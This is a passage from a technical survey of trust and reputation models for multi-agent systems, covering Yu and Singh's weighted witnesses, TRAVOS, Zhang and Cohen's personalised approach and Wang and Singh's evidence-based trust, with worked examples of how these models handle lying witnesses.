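At cycle 5,000, using six witnesses instead of one reduced the error only from 20% to 17%. Yu and Singh suggest that inverters were too rare for the number of witnesses to matter much, and that the weights accounted for most of the reduction in error. The referral network improved with use. At the start an agent could reach only 10% of the witnesses to a given agent, but after 15,000 cycles it could reach half.

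These results do not isolate the effect of the weights, because Yu and Singh compared early cycles with later ones and did not run the same population without weighting. The agents began knowing nothing about one another, so some of the early error probably came from ignorance and would have disappeared with experience even without weighting. Yu and colleagues also credit part of the improvement in their similar 2004 experiments to agents replacing bad neighbours with better ones.

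The 2004 version replaces Dempster's rule with a weighted average of the witnesses' ratings, and it updates weights from the undiscounted rating. In simulations with 100 peers, inverters' weights fell to about 0.13 after 20 queries per peer. Exaggerators lost very little weight, and witnesses that understated their ratings with α at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 still had average weights of 0.96, 0.91 and 0.86. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the method detects lies of different degrees. But at α = 0.3 the lie turns a rating of 0.8 into 0.46, which is enough for B to lose the job, and the liar keeps most of its influence.

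As printed, the new average divides by the number of witnesses instead of the sum of their weights, so a witness with no weight counts as if it had given a rating of 0. After three lies, L's weight would be 0.34 and B's score would be 0.62, lower than the 0.65 it had when A believed L completely. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives B a score of 0.74, and A hires B.

Liang and Shi used that corrected division when they compared the 2004 method with four others in *Performance Evaluation of Rating Aggregation Algorithms in Reputation Systems*. They simulated 300 peers over 2,000 steps. When 20% of witnesses inverted their ratings, 78.2% of the services peers received were good under the weighted method, compared with 78.8% under a plain average and 75.8% when peers chose providers at random. The weighted method also needed the most storage and communication and took nearly twice as long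 to run as the plain average.

Yu and Singh's method did better against collusion than against exaggeration. When 80% of witnesses were dishonest and colluded, it came second of the five methods at 75.7%, against 73.1% for the plain average. When 80% exaggerated, it came last at 68.1%. Liang and Shi call its performance the worst overall, and suggest that this may be partly because its weights can only decrease.

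The comparison is not entirely neutral, because Liang and Shi had proposed plain averaging themselves. They gave testimony a fixed share of each trust score, whereas Yu and colleagues let an agent's own experience replace testimony over time. When 70% of the providers were consistently bad, the weighted method also beat the plain average, by 42.5% to 37.8%.

### Lies that A never discovers

Yu and Singh's liars follow one formula throughout, and the two researchers acknowledge that they assumed consistent behaviour for simplicity. They argue that the method would also work on witnesses that lie only to some agents or only some of the time. Each agent keeps its own weights, so a witness loses standing with those it deceives, and occasional lies would lower its weight more slowly. They did not test either case. (Salehi-Abari and White, in *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed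 Agent Systems*, did defeat a Yu and Singh rule with cyclic cheating, but it was a rule from 2000 for an agent's own dealings.)

Selective lying is a greater threat than this suggests. If L lies only about B, it keeps nearly all its weight between lies, because its accurate reports about other providers reduce that weight little or not at all. A successful lie about B doesn't reduce L's weight either, because A then turns B down and never sees B's work. In the 2004 version, the exclusion is permanent, because an agent marks any stranger it estimates to be below the threshold as unreliable and never deals with it again.

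Collusion slows the detection of liars even when agents eventually catch them. Yu and colleagues simulated ten malicious peers that spoke well of one another and badly of everyone else. The colluders' weights fell more slowly than those of ten independent liars, and the group cheated some peers more than once.

The referrals are also open to attack, since a dishonest neighbour can send A only to its accomplices. A could notice afterwards who had recommended them. Yu and colleagues suggest giving less weight to agents that make bad referrals, but they left this to future work.

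A liar whose weight has fallen sharply can also return under a new name, because an unknown witness starts with a weight of 1. Yu and colleagues make joining harder by requiring a new peer to exchange cryptographic keys with existing peers, which may refuse. This slows L down, but once a few peers accept the new identity, its testimony counts as much as L's did before the first lie.

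## TRAVOS: judging witnesses by their record

Yu and Singh's agents keep one weight for each witness, and that weight can only fall. In TRAVOS, published three years later, A instead judges each report by what happened after that witness's earlier reports of a similar kind. A witness can therefore regain credit, and A can believe a witness's praise while ignoring its criticism.

Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006) designed TRAVOS for the Grid, a network in which organisations share computing resources. Agents there form temporary coalitions called virtual organisations. TRAVOS stands for "Trust and Reputation model for Agent-based Virtual OrganisationS".

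### When A needs witnesses

A starts with its own dealings. If B has kept *m* contracts with A and broken *n*, A's trust in B, written τ, is the expected value of the beta distribution for those counts, as in the beta reputation system. TRAVOS adds a measure of confidence, which is the probability that B's true success rate lies within a margin ε of that estimate. With *f* as the beta density for A's counts,

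$$\gamma = \int_{\tau-\varepsilon}^{\tau+\varepsilon} f(x \mid m+1,\, n+1)\,dx$$

A asks witnesses only if γ is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise it relies on its own experience, so lying witnesses cannot influence it. A worked example in Teacy's doctoral thesis, *Agent-Based Trust and Reputation in the Context of Inaccurate Information Sources* (University of Southampton, 2006), uses a margin of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.95. With those settings, an agent that has never dealt with B has a confidence of 0.4. Ten dealings, eight of them good, would raise it to 0.92, so the agent would still ask witnesses.

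If every witness told the truth and B treated all its customers alike, A could add up the reports and get the same result as if it had seen every job itself. Teacy and colleagues expect neither condition to hold in general. For example, B may work harder for a valued client, whose honest praise would then mislead A. TRAVOS does not try to distinguish this from lying, because in both cases the witness's reports fail to predict the service A will get.

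### Step one: what happened after similar reports

TRAVOS divides the range from 0 to 1 into five equal bins and treats two reports as similar if their expected values fall in the same bin. It has to group reports somehow because A may never receive the same one twice. A then estimates the witness's accuracy, ρ, as follows.

1. Convert the report (*m*, *n*) into its expected value, (*m* + 1)/(*m* + *n* + 2), and find its bin.
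2. Take every job that A gave to a provider after this witness had made a report in that bin, whichever provider it was, and count the successes and failures.
3. Draw the beta distribution for those counts. The accuracy is the share of its area that lies inside the bin.

L's report of (2, 8) has an expected value of 0.25, which falls in the second bin, from 0.2 to 0.4. Suppose L has made ten reports in this bin before, A used the providers anyway, and eight of the ten jobs succeeded. The distribution for eight successes and two failures has 0.6% of its area between 0.2 and 0.4, so L's accuracy is 0.006.

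W1's report of (8, 2) has an expected value of 0.75, which falls in the fourth bin. If eight of ten jobs also succeeded after W1's earlier reports in that bin, the distribution is the same, but the accuracy is the area between 0.6 and 0.8. That area is 0.50, which is low for a witness whose record matches its report exactly.

This is partly because ten jobs leave the curve wide, and partly because a success rate of 0.8 lies on the edge of the bin. Even 80 successes in 100 jobs would give W1 an accuracy of only about 0.54, whereas 70 successes in 100, well inside the bin, would give 0.97. Teacy and colleagues note that the width of the bins determines how much error A accepts from a witness.

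TRAVOS gives a witness with no record an accuracy of 0.2, because a flat curve has a fifth of its area in each bin. It therefore gives strangers' reports little weight, while Yu and Singh's model gives them full weight. A witness's accuracy also falls quickly after false reports. If A hires one provider that L has slandered and the job goes well, L's accuracy for such reports falls from 0.2 to 0.12, and after three such jobs it is 0.024.

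### Step two: shrinking the report

TRAVOS doesn't discard a doubtful report. It moves the report towards the flat distribution, which stands for having no information, and moves it further the lower the accuracy. If the report's distribution has mean *E* and standard deviation σ, the adjusted values are

$$\bar{E} = 0.5 + \rho\,(E - 0.5), \qquad \bar{\sigma} = \sigma_u + \rho\,(\sigma - \sigma_u)$$

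where $\sigma_u$, about 0.289, is the standard deviation of the flat distribution. A then works out which counts would have produced a beta distribution with the adjusted mean and standard deviation:

$$\bar{m} = \frac{\bar{E}^2(1-\bar{E})}{\bar{\sigma}^2} - \bar{E} - 1, \qquad \bar{n} = \frac{(1-\bar{E})^2\,\bar{E}}{\bar{\sigma}^2} - (1-\bar{E}) - 1$$

It adds these reduced counts, instead of the reported ones, to any experience of its own. The table gives the result for A's four witnesses, assuming that A has seen ten outcomes in the relevant bin for each and that the honest witnesses' past reports exactly matched the outcomes.

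| Witness | Report (good, bad) | Bin | Outcomes after similar reports | Accuracy | Report counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | (8, 2) | 0.6–0.8 | (8, 2) | 0.50 | (1.9, 0.7) |
| W2 | (7, 3) | 0.6–0.8 | (7, 3) | 0.54 | (1.9, 1.0) |
| W3 | (9, 1) | 0.8–1.0 | (9, 1) | 0.68 | (3.7, 0.8) |
| L | (2, 8) | 0.2–0.4 | (8, 2) | 0.006 | (0.01, 0.01) |

L's report now adds almost nothing to the total, which is about (7.5, 2.5), so B scores 0.71 and A hires B. If L brings two accomplices with records as bad as its own, the score is still 0.71, because A judges each witness separately, regardless of how many agree. Under the majority filter, the same two accomplices drove B's score down to 0.22.

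But B's score is only slightly above A's bar of 0.70. The honest witnesses saw 30 jobs between them, and TRAVOS counts these as about ten, so the imaginary good job and bad job that every provider starts with pull the score noticeably towards 0.5. If one of the ten jobs after W3's earlier reports had failed, W3's accuracy would be 0.38, B would score 0.66, and A would turn B down even without L's influence. Longer records would fix this by raising the honest witnesses' accuracy. With an accuracy of 0.97, W2's (7, 3) would count as (6.4, 2.8).

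Teacy's thesis works through a similar case. An agent needs a supplier of web content, and the candidate with the best score has done only three jobs for it, all good. The agent's confidence in that candidate is 0.87, below the threshold, so it asks three witnesses. Two report (4, 1) and (3, 0). The third, secretly a competitor, reports (15, 46), which brings the pooled score down to 0.32 and makes another supplier look best. But 11 of the 15 jobs that followed the competitor's earlier reports in the same bin had succeeded. The agent therefore puts the competitor's accuracy at 0.0049, the score recovers to 0.74, and the agent picks the original candidate.

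### Inflated counts

L dominated the majority filter by claiming to have seen B do 1,000 jobs. TRAVOS prevents this by adjusting the standard deviation instead of the counts. A very large count makes a very narrow distribution, so widening it even slightly removes most of the evidence. The table shows how much evidence L's claim provides at different levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy | (200, 800) counts as |
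|---|---|
| 0.006 | (0.01, 0.02) |
| 0.2 (no record) | (0.5, 1.0) |
| 0.5 | (2.2, 4.9) |
| 0.9 | (24, 82) |

At an accuracy of 0.5, a thousand claimed jobs count as about seven. Honest witnesses with long experience are discounted just as heavily, because A cannot tell real jobs from invented ones. A uses most of what they know only once they have become almost perfectly predictable.

### The comparison with the majority filter

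Teacy and colleagues tested the model on 101 simulated providers, whose true success rates ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A consumer estimated these rates using reports from 20 witnesses. Some witnesses reported accurately, some added random noise, and some inverted their reports. The share of accurate witnesses was 100%, 50% or 0%, and the experimenters averaged the error over 50 independent runs for each population.

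They compared TRAVOS with Whitby and colleagues' majority filter and with a baseline that always guessed 0.5, whose average error for these providers is about 0.25. In this test, the consumer had no dealings of its own with the providers, and they varied how many past dealings it had with each witness. *Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2005), an earlier account of the same experiments, graphs the results for 0 to 200 past dealings.

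Where witnesses lied, TRAVOS was always at least as accurate as the filter. TRAVOS's error fell as the record grew, while the filter's stayed the same because it doesn't use the record. Both methods still beat the constant guess when half the witnesses lied. The filter was slightly more accurate only when all the witnesses were noisy and the consumer had fewer than ten past dealings with each. Teacy and colleagues think removing outliers helped in that case because the noise averaged out to zero.

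When all 20 witnesses lied, both methods did worse than guessing 0.5, though the lies affected TRAVOS less. Caution limits the harm, but a liar's report still pulls the estimate the wrong way as long as the liar's accuracy is above zero.

A second experiment allowed the consumer up to 20 dealings with each provider and fixed its past dealings with each witness at ten. When half the witnesses lied, adding testimony to direct experience temporarily made the estimates worse than direct experience alone, because ten dealings were too few for the consumer to discount the liars completely. The effect disappeared when the experimenters raised the number of past dealings with each witness to 20.

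These results show that the method works once A has a record. They are less informative about how A would get one, because the experimenters filled in the history before each run and the consumer only made estimates. In a real market, a successful slander adds nothing to the bin, because A never sees the provider's work. L's low accuracy in the example depends on A going ahead ten times despite L's reports, perhaps because other witnesses outweighed L or A already knew the providers. Witnesses start with low accuracy in TRAVOS, so A is more likely to go ahead despite such reports than in Yu and Singh's model.

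Teacy and colleagues also said that further experiments were needed to compare TRAVOS with Yu and Singh's method, which takes the most similar approach.

### Informative liars and TRAVOS-C

A witness that always inverts its reports is as informative as an honest one if the listener knows to reverse them, but TRAVOS can only ignore such reports. Teacy's thesis gives the example of Bob, who says he received an orange every time Alice gives him an apple. Anyone who knows this habit can infer that Bob received an apple when he says "orange".

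The thesis describes the two-step adjustment as a heuristic and proposes a successor, TRAVOS-C, which derives the treatment of witnesses from Bayesian theory. TRAVOS-C can use consistently biased reports and handle outcomes that vary continuously, such as delivery times, whereas TRAVOS recognises only success and failure. TRAVOS-C can also learn that certain witnesses tend to give similar opinions, so that evidence against one of them counts against the group. That would help identify accomplices, whom TRAVOS must identify one at a time.

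### What TRAVOS assumes

The model assumes that providers do not change. Suppose W1 truthfully reports (8, 2), but B then gets worse and fails A five times in a row. A adds the five failures to W1's record, which lowers W1's accuracy from 0.50 to 0.28. Teacy and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is often unsafe and leave removing it to future work.

Zhang (2011), in *Extensive Experimental Validation of a Personalized Approach for Coping with Unfair Ratings*, measured the effect in a simulated marketplace like the one Zhang and colleagues used to test the majority filter. When sellers switched once from honest to dishonest, TRAVOS's ability to identify lying buyers fell nearly to the level of random guessing. It suffered less when sellers cheated first and reformed later, because buyers had already stopped dealing with them. It is unclear how closely the test followed the original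 model, because Zhang describes a witness's accuracy as the expected value of the distribution, whereas Teacy and colleagues use the area inside the bin. For L's record of eight successes and two failures, the expected value is 0.75 and the area is 0.006.

TRAVOS also assumes that witnesses are consistent within a bin. Accurate praise doesn't make L more credible when it reports a failure, because praise and criticism fall in different bins. But L can gain that credibility by reporting truthfully on bad providers before it lies about B. Suppose A has seen three successes in ten jobs after such reports. L's accuracy in the second bin is then 0.54, its lie about B counts as (0.8, 2.1), and B's score drops from 0.71 to 0.62. In *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2012), Lizi Zhang tested this strategy, known as camouflage, and five other attacks on four models, including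 TRAVOS. None of the models withstood all six.

More basically, A needs enough shared history with its witnesses. On its first day A has no records, so it assigns every witness an accuracy of 0.2. The four reports then give B a score of 0.55, and leaving out L's report would raise it only to 0.60. A turns B down either way, so its caution protects it from L but also keeps it from using the three honest reports. L can exploit the same starting value by whitewashing, which means returning under a new name. This raises L's accuracy from 0.006 to 0.2 and lowers B's score from 0.71 to 0.68, which is enough for A to turn B down.

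A also has to keep records and search them every time it judges a report. According to *Explaining reputation assessments* (2020), the entry TRAVOS stores for each interaction includes the witness, the provider, the kind of service, the witness's opinion and the rating A gave afterwards.

In Teacy's thesis, each organisation has a reputation broker, an agent that adds up its members' experience and answers on their behalf. This reduces the number of messages, but A can judge only the broker as a whole, so it may not detect a liar among honest colleagues. A must also avoid asking a broker and one of its members about the same provider, or it will count the member's evidence twice.

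### The personalised approach: public evidence about witnesses

A newcomer has no record of its own about L, but other agents may have one. Zhang and Cohen combine an agent's own record with other agents' records in *A Personalized Approach to Address Unfair Ratings in Multiagent Reputation Systems*. Their approach needs a central server that stores every agent's ratings, each of which is either good or bad.

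The first ingredient is the witness's private reputation with A. The server looks for providers that both have rated in the same short time window, and pairs A's latest rating with the witness's closest earlier one. If $N_{pos}$ of the $N_{all}$ pairs agree, the private reputation is

$$R_{pri} = \frac{N_{pos}+1}{N_{all}+2}$$

Because only ratings from the same window are compared, a provider's later collapse does not discredit an honest witness. Only the latest rating in a window counts, so a witness gains nothing by flooding the system with ratings.

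The second ingredient, public reputation, uses the same formula for a different question, which is how often the witness's ratings agreed with the majority of ratings for the same provider. The approach relies on public reputation only as far as private evidence is lacking. It sets a minimum number of pairs from the error ε that A tolerates and the confidence γ it wants, and then mixes the two:

$$N_{min} = -\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{1-\gamma}{2}, \qquad w = \min\!\left(\frac{N_{all}}{N_{min}},\,1\right), \qquad Tr = w\,R_{pri} + (1-w)\,R_{pub}$$

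A needs 29 pairs for a tolerated error of 0.2 and a confidence of 0.8. In Zhang and Cohen's example, A has 15, so *w* is 0.52. A witness that has always told the truth gets a trust of 0.95, and one that has always lied gets 0.05.

A later version, Zhang and Cohen (2008), in *Evaluating the trustworthiness of advice about seller agents in e-marketplaces*, uses this trust to discount testimony. A report of *p* good and *q* bad outcomes in a time window counts as

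$$p' = \frac{2\,Tr\,p}{(1-Tr)(p+q)+2}, \qquad q' = \frac{2\,Tr\,q}{(1-Tr)(p+q)+2}$$

This makes a large difference to A on its first day. Suppose each of the four witnesses has ten public ratings, and W1, W2 and W3 agreed with the majority every time while L never did. The honest witnesses then have a trust of 0.92 and L has 0.08. If each report falls within one time window, B scores 0.77, compared with 0.55 under TRAVOS, and A hires B.

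The weakness is the majority, as it was for Whitby and colleagues' filter. If most raters in the system lie, the trust values swap, and B scores 0.30 even though L is the only liar reporting on it. Private evidence corrects this, but how soon depends on the settings. Zhang and Cohen work out their example again with a dishonest majority and the same 15 pairs:

| Error A tolerates | Pairs needed | Trust in the honest witness | Trust in the liar |
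|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 115 | 0.157 | 0.843 |
| 0.2 | 29 | 0.508 | 0.492 |
| 0.25 | 19 | 0.751 | 0.249 |

They take this as a sign of robustness, since A can adjust by relying more on private reputation. But to do so, A must accept less precision, because an agent that demands more precision waits longer before trusting its own experience and believes the liar in the meantime. To choose the right tolerance, A would have to know that most raters are lying.

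In one of Zhang and Cohen's simulations, 48 of 80 witnesses were dishonest, and the combined method still gave a witness less trust the more it lied. A version that used public reputation alone began to reward lying once more than 60% of the dishonest witnesses' ratings were unfair. But the consumer in this experiment had rated 80 of the 100 providers itself, so it had plenty of private evidence.

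In Zhang's 2011 experiments, the personalised approach performed better than TRAVOS throughout. Its lead was largest among buyers with little experience, the case it was meant for. Its performance was worse when 40% of buyers lied, because it still used public evidence that the liars had distorted. Above 50%, it relied on private evidence alone. Zhang had set the weight of private evidence to give the best performance in each case, and left the question of how buyers could learn that weight themselves to future work.

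## Evidence-based trust: certainty, discounting and updating

TRAVOS calculates how confident A should be in its own estimate, but uses the result only to decide whether to ask witnesses. Between 2007 and 2011, Yonghong Wang, Chung-Wei Hang and Munindar Singh made certainty part of the trust value itself. In their approach, certainty affects how much weight A gives a witness's report and how much A revises its opinion of that witness after seeing the provider's work.

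Suppose one provider has done 1 good job out of 2, and another has done 100 out of 200. Both have a success rate of 0.5, but two more good jobs would raise the first to 0.75 and the second only to 0.505. An agent that needs a rate above 0.7 can safely reject the second provider, but it has too little evidence to judge the first.

### Measuring certainty

Wang and Singh, in *Formal Trust Model for Multiagent Systems*, introduced their measure of certainty in 2007. They started from the curve that the beta reputation system draws for *r* good and *s* bad outcomes. With no evidence the curve is a flat line at height 1, and evidence pushes it away from that line. Certainty is half the area between the two:

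$$c(r,s) = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 \left|\frac{x^r(1-x)^s}{\int_0^1 y^r(1-y)^s\,dy} - 1\right| dx$$

The formula includes a half because the area between the curve and the line is the same above the line as below it. For one good and one bad job, the curve is 6*x*(1 − *x*), which is above the line between *x* = 0.211 and *x* = 0.789. Between those points, the area under the curve is 0.770 and the area under the line is 0.577, so the certainty is 0.19.

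The table compares this measure with an earlier formula by Jøsang, *t*/(*t* + 1), where *t* is the total number of jobs.

| Evidence (good, bad) | Certainty | Jøsang's formula |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| (1, 1) | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| (4, 0) | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| (3, 1) | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| (2, 2) | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| (8, 2) | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| (5, 5) | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| (50, 50) | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| (100, 100) | 0.82 | 1.00 |

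More evidence can lower certainty if it conflicts with earlier evidence, as in the first two rows. In Jøsang's formula, certainty depends only on the number of jobs. In Yu and Singh's model, every row would have a certainty of 1.

Wang and Singh, in *Evidence-Based Trust*, prove three properties. If the proportion of good jobs stays the same, certainty rises with the number of jobs and approaches 1. If the number of jobs stays the same, certainty is lowest when half of them were good, and it rises as the outcomes become more one-sided. And evidence converts into trust one to one. With α = *r*/(*r* + *s*), the trust value has three parts:

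$$b = \alpha c, \qquad d = (1-\alpha)c, \qquad u = 1-c$$

These are belief, disbelief and uncertainty, the same three quantities that Yu and Singh's witnesses report. W1's counts (8, 2) become (0.42, 0.10, 0.48). Each triple corresponds to exactly one pair of counts, so an agent can convert in either direction without losing information. No formula is known for converting a triple back to counts, so a program computes the proportion α from the triple and searches for the total count that gives the right certainty.

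### Passing trust along a chain and merging reports

The conversion is useful because reports are easier to discount as beliefs and easier to merge as counts. Wang and Singh (2006), in *Trust Representation and Aggregation in a Distributed Agent System*, defined an operator for each step. To discount a report, A shrinks the report's belief and disbelief as Yu and Singh's agents do, but uses its own belief in the witness as the weight. To merge several reports, A converts them back into counts and adds them.

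If A's belief in W1 is 0.2, W1's report becomes (0.084, 0.02, 0.896), which corresponds to counts of (0.43, 0.11). The ten reported jobs now count as about half a job, but 80% of that evidence is still favorable. A's low opinion of W1 only makes A less certain about B. Under Marsh's rule, by contrast, distrust of a witness could turn its criticism into praise.

*Operators for Propagating Trust and their Evaluation in Social Networks* (Hang, Wang and Singh, 2008) proposed multiplying the reported counts instead, which would turn W1's report into (1.6, 0.4). This needs no search, and the program took 0.12 milliseconds per link instead of 133. Hang, Wang and Singh tested both rules on FilmTrust, a film-rating network with 538 users, and on a sample from a network of 39,246 encryption keys. They removed a direct trust rating, estimated it from the remaining chains, and compared the estimate with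 the original. Both rules predicted the proportion of good outcomes about equally well, and multiplying the counts predicted belief more accurately.

However, a witness can manipulate the faster rule by inflating its counts. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (Wang, Hang and Singh, 2011) starts every new witness with a record of (1, 1), which gives a belief of 0.10. On A's first day, all four witnesses have this record, and B scores about 0.65 under either rule, as it did when A added up the reports. If L claims to have seen 1,000 jobs, 800 of them bad, the faster rule counts this as (19, 77) and B scores 0.22. Under the 2006 rule, a discounted report can never be more certain than A's belief in the witness, so L's claim counts as less than half a job and B scores about 0.56.

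A must also avoid counting a witness more than once when its report arrives through several chains. In an example by Hang and colleagues, two witnesses have seen 70 good jobs and 5 bad ones, but one witness's report reaches the asking agent by three routes, so the merged total is 118 good and 10 bad. Their remedy is to keep only the chain with the highest belief, but this did not improve accuracy in their tests because it discarded too much evidence. *Shin*, a successor by Hang, Zhang and Singh (2013), also compares assessments from acquaintances that the two agents share, which helps when few trustworthy chains exist.

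### Revising trust in a witness

Once A has used B, it can check what the witnesses said. Wang and colleagues score each report by how far it was, on average, from what A observed. If A's own jobs had a success rate of α and the witness reported (*r′*, *s′*), the report's accuracy is

$$q = 1-\sqrt{\left(\alpha-\frac{r'+1}{r'+s'+2}\right)^2+\frac{(r'+1)(s'+1)}{(r'+s'+2)^2(r'+s'+3)}}$$

The first term under the root is the squared distance between A's success rate and the mean of the report's beta distribution. The second is the variance of that distribution, so a report based on little evidence scores lower even if its mean matches A's success rate.

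A keeps a record of accurate and inaccurate reports for each witness, $(r_R, s_R)$, and updates it as follows:

$$r_R \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,r_R + c\,c'\,q, \qquad s_R \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,s_R + c\,c'\,(1-q)$$

Here *c* is the certainty of A's own evidence and *c′* is the certainty of the report. The update is large only if both are high, because A learns little about a witness when the report is vague or when A's own evidence comes from only a few jobs. The factor β is the share of the old record that A forgets at each update.

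Suppose A gives B ten jobs and eight succeed. The table shows what one update adds to each record, and A's belief in each witness if A repeats this with other providers like B and hears the same reports each time.

| Witness | Report | Accuracy | Added to record | Belief after 10 rounds, β = 0 | Belief after many rounds, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | (8, 2) | 0.87 | (0.24, 0.04) | 0.26 | 0.21 |
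| W2 | (7, 3) | 0.81 | (0.20, 0.05) | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| W3 | (9, 1) | 0.89 | (0.28, 0.03) | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| L | (2, 8) | 0.44 | (0.12, 0.15) | 0.15 | 0.07 |

L has inverted the truth, but A still records the report as 44% accurate, because it was wrong by 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. The lowest accuracy A can record depends on the provider's success rate. If B succeeded half the time, A would record even the worst possible lie as 50% accurate.

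Without forgetting, A's belief in L rises from 0.10 to 0.15 over ten lies. Belief is the proportion of accurate reports in L's record multiplied by A's certainty about that record. The lies lower the proportion slightly, but they also lengthen the record, which raises A's certainty. Forgetting corrects this by erasing the neutral record that L started with. B's score is then about 0.75, compared with 0.71 without forgetting, and A hires B in both cases. TRAVOS penalizes L much more heavily, putting its accuracy at 0.006 after ten such lies.

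### The rules this one replaced

The usual linear rule of thumb defines accuracy as one minus the difference between the reported and observed success rates. Wang and colleagues object that this treats a guess based on a fraction of a job like a report based on a hundred jobs. They also reject two more elaborate rules. The max-certainty rule, from their own earlier work, measures how plausible the reported rate is given A's evidence. The sensitivity rule, which they credit to Teacy and colleagues, measures how plausible A's observed rate is given the witness's evidence.

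One case for comparing the rules is a witness that reports a success rate of 0.55 when agent A has observed 0.50. A good rule should treat this report as nearly right.

| Rule | A saw 2 jobs, witness reports 2 | A saw 2, witness reports 400 | A saw 400, witness reports 2 | A saw 400, witness reports 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Max-certainty | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
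| Sensitivity | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| 2011 rule | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

Wang and colleagues prove that under max-certainty and sensitivity, accuracy falls to zero as the evidence grows, however small the discrepancy. Under their own rule, it approaches the value given by the linear rule of thumb. The new rule is therefore almost identical to the rule of thumb for well-documented reports, and in practice differs from it mostly on vague ones.

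### Simulations with changing behaviour

*An Adaptive Probabilistic Trust Model and its Evaluation*, by Hang, Wang and Singh, describes an experiment in which half of the recommenders and half of the witnesses lied by reporting the opposite, and the provider switched between good and bad service every two cycles. The true average was 0.50, and the final estimates were 0.52 for max-certainty, 0.56 for the linear rule and 0.65 for Jøsang's model. This is a weak test of lie detection, because the opposite of 0.5 is also 0.5. Hang, Wang and Singh saw little practical advantage in how their model handled conflicting evidence.

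A more telling simulation in the 2011 paper has a provider that succeeds 90% of the time and two witnesses that report on it, one of which starts lying at step 50 of 100. The client's estimate of the provider's success rate drops from 0.90 to about 0.71, then recovers to 0.88 within about five steps. Its trust in the lying witness falls from 0.98 to 0.15 in about ten steps. Trust can fall this quickly only because the client forgets older reports; otherwise, fifty accurate reports would outweigh ten false ones. The estimate recovers with only one honest witness out of two, but the client keeps checking the reports against the provider's actual work.

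Wang and colleagues also compared the update rules on witnesses that followed six patterns, including random, periodic and suddenly deteriorating behaviour, and found no significant differences in average error. They report that the new rule had a clearer advantage against a witness that begins to exaggerate its evidence, for example by reporting (40, 10) after seeing (4, 1). In their graph, trust in this witness falls only under the new rule. This is hard to reconcile with the formula. If the true rate is 0.8, the formula gives the exaggerated report an accuracy of 0.94 and the honest one 0.82, because both have the right proportion but the exaggerated report has a smaller variance.

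Providers change too, and a fixed forgetting factor has to suit all of them. Wang and colleagues let A treat its own past record of a provider as if it were another witness. If new jobs match the record, A trusts its history more and keeps more of it. (The printed algorithm swaps the credit for accuracy and inaccuracy, but their explanation is clear.) Suppose a provider does 40 good jobs out of 50 and then only 25 out of 50. Starting from the suggested initial trust in history, A would keep about five sixths of the old record and estimate the provider's success rate at 0.64, against 0.65 with no forgetting. One bad batch therefore causes little forgetting, and A discounts the past heavily only after repeated surprises.

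In the simulations, this method beat every fixed factor on providers with a constant 90% success rate. For providers that suddenly deteriorated, heavy fixed forgetting predicted well but left A with little evidence and low certainty. No method could predict a provider that alternated every two steps; all had errors of around 0.5.

### The Amazon Marketplace test

Wang and Singh tested the certainty measure on five Amazon sellers of the *Slumdog Millionaire* soundtrack. They went through each seller's ratings in order and used the earlier ones to predict the next. The table gives the average prediction error on Amazon's one-to-five-star scale.

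| Method | Seller A | Seller B | Seller C | Seller D | Seller E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's plain average | 0.473 | 0.287 | 0.233 | 0.135 | 0.502 |
| Jøsang's model | 0.557 | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.195 | 0.530 |
| Wang and Singh | 0.388 | 0.244 | 0.186 | 0.122 | 0.445 |

For every seller, their error was 10% to 20% lower than that of the plain average. They acknowledge that marketplace ratings are mostly positive, partly because sellers with poor ratings do not last long enough to collect many ratings.

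The 2011 test of automatic forgetting also used five sellers, with 1,034 ratings in total. The average error was 0.34, compared with 0.35 for the best fixed factor, which kept 82% of past evidence at each step. The gain is tiny, but the automatic method did not need to find the best factor first. The scale of these errors is unclear. Wang and colleagues say they converted ratings to a range from 0 to 1, where an error of 0.34 would be more than a whole star, but the figures resemble the earlier ones on the five-star scale. Both tests involved only predicting a seller's next rating, not identifying lying raters.

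### Vague lies and thin evidence

A liar can reduce its punishment by being vague. If L reports a single failed job, (0, 1), the certainty of its report is 0.25 instead of 0.52. After its ten jobs with B, A updates L's record by half as much as before and counts the report as 48% accurate. An honest witness that has seen one good job scores only 73%, so vagueness also narrows the gap between honest witnesses and liars.

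The 2006 discounting rule gives such a report more weight than its evidence justifies. When A's belief in a witness is 0.10, W1's ten jobs shrink to about a quarter of a job, or 2% of their original weight, while a single failed job keeps 7%. If A has no record of anyone, two strangers who each report one failure lower B's score from 0.79 to 0.66, even though three honest witnesses saw thirty jobs. If A multiplied the counts instead, it would take five such strangers to cause the same drop, but a single inflated count can defeat that rule.

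When A has little evidence of its own about B, the update can favor the liar. If A has given B only one job and it fails, which happens one time in five, L's slander scores 0.72 for accuracy and W1's honest report scores 0.24. The low certainty of A's evidence limits the damage, since the update adds a total of only 0.13 to each witness's record, compared with 0.27 after ten jobs. Over many one-job checks, W1's accuracy would still average 0.63 and L's 0.34.

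The update also requires the provider to have done at least one job. On A's first day, B scores only 0.65, so A turns B down and L's record stays at (1, 1).

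## FIRE: several sources of trust, and references an agent carries itself

Most of the models described so far give A little help on its first day, when it knows neither B nor any of the witnesses. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, gave A more to go on. Their model, FIRE, is named after *fides* (Latin for trust) and reputation. It combines four sources of evidence, so that A can still reach an estimate when some of them are missing:

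- *Interaction trust* comes from A's own dealings with B.
- *Role-based trust* comes from rules that A's owner writes. One might state that sellers usually deliver slightly less than they promise.
- *Witness reputation* comes from the ratings of other agents, which A finds through referrals much as in Yu and Singh's model.
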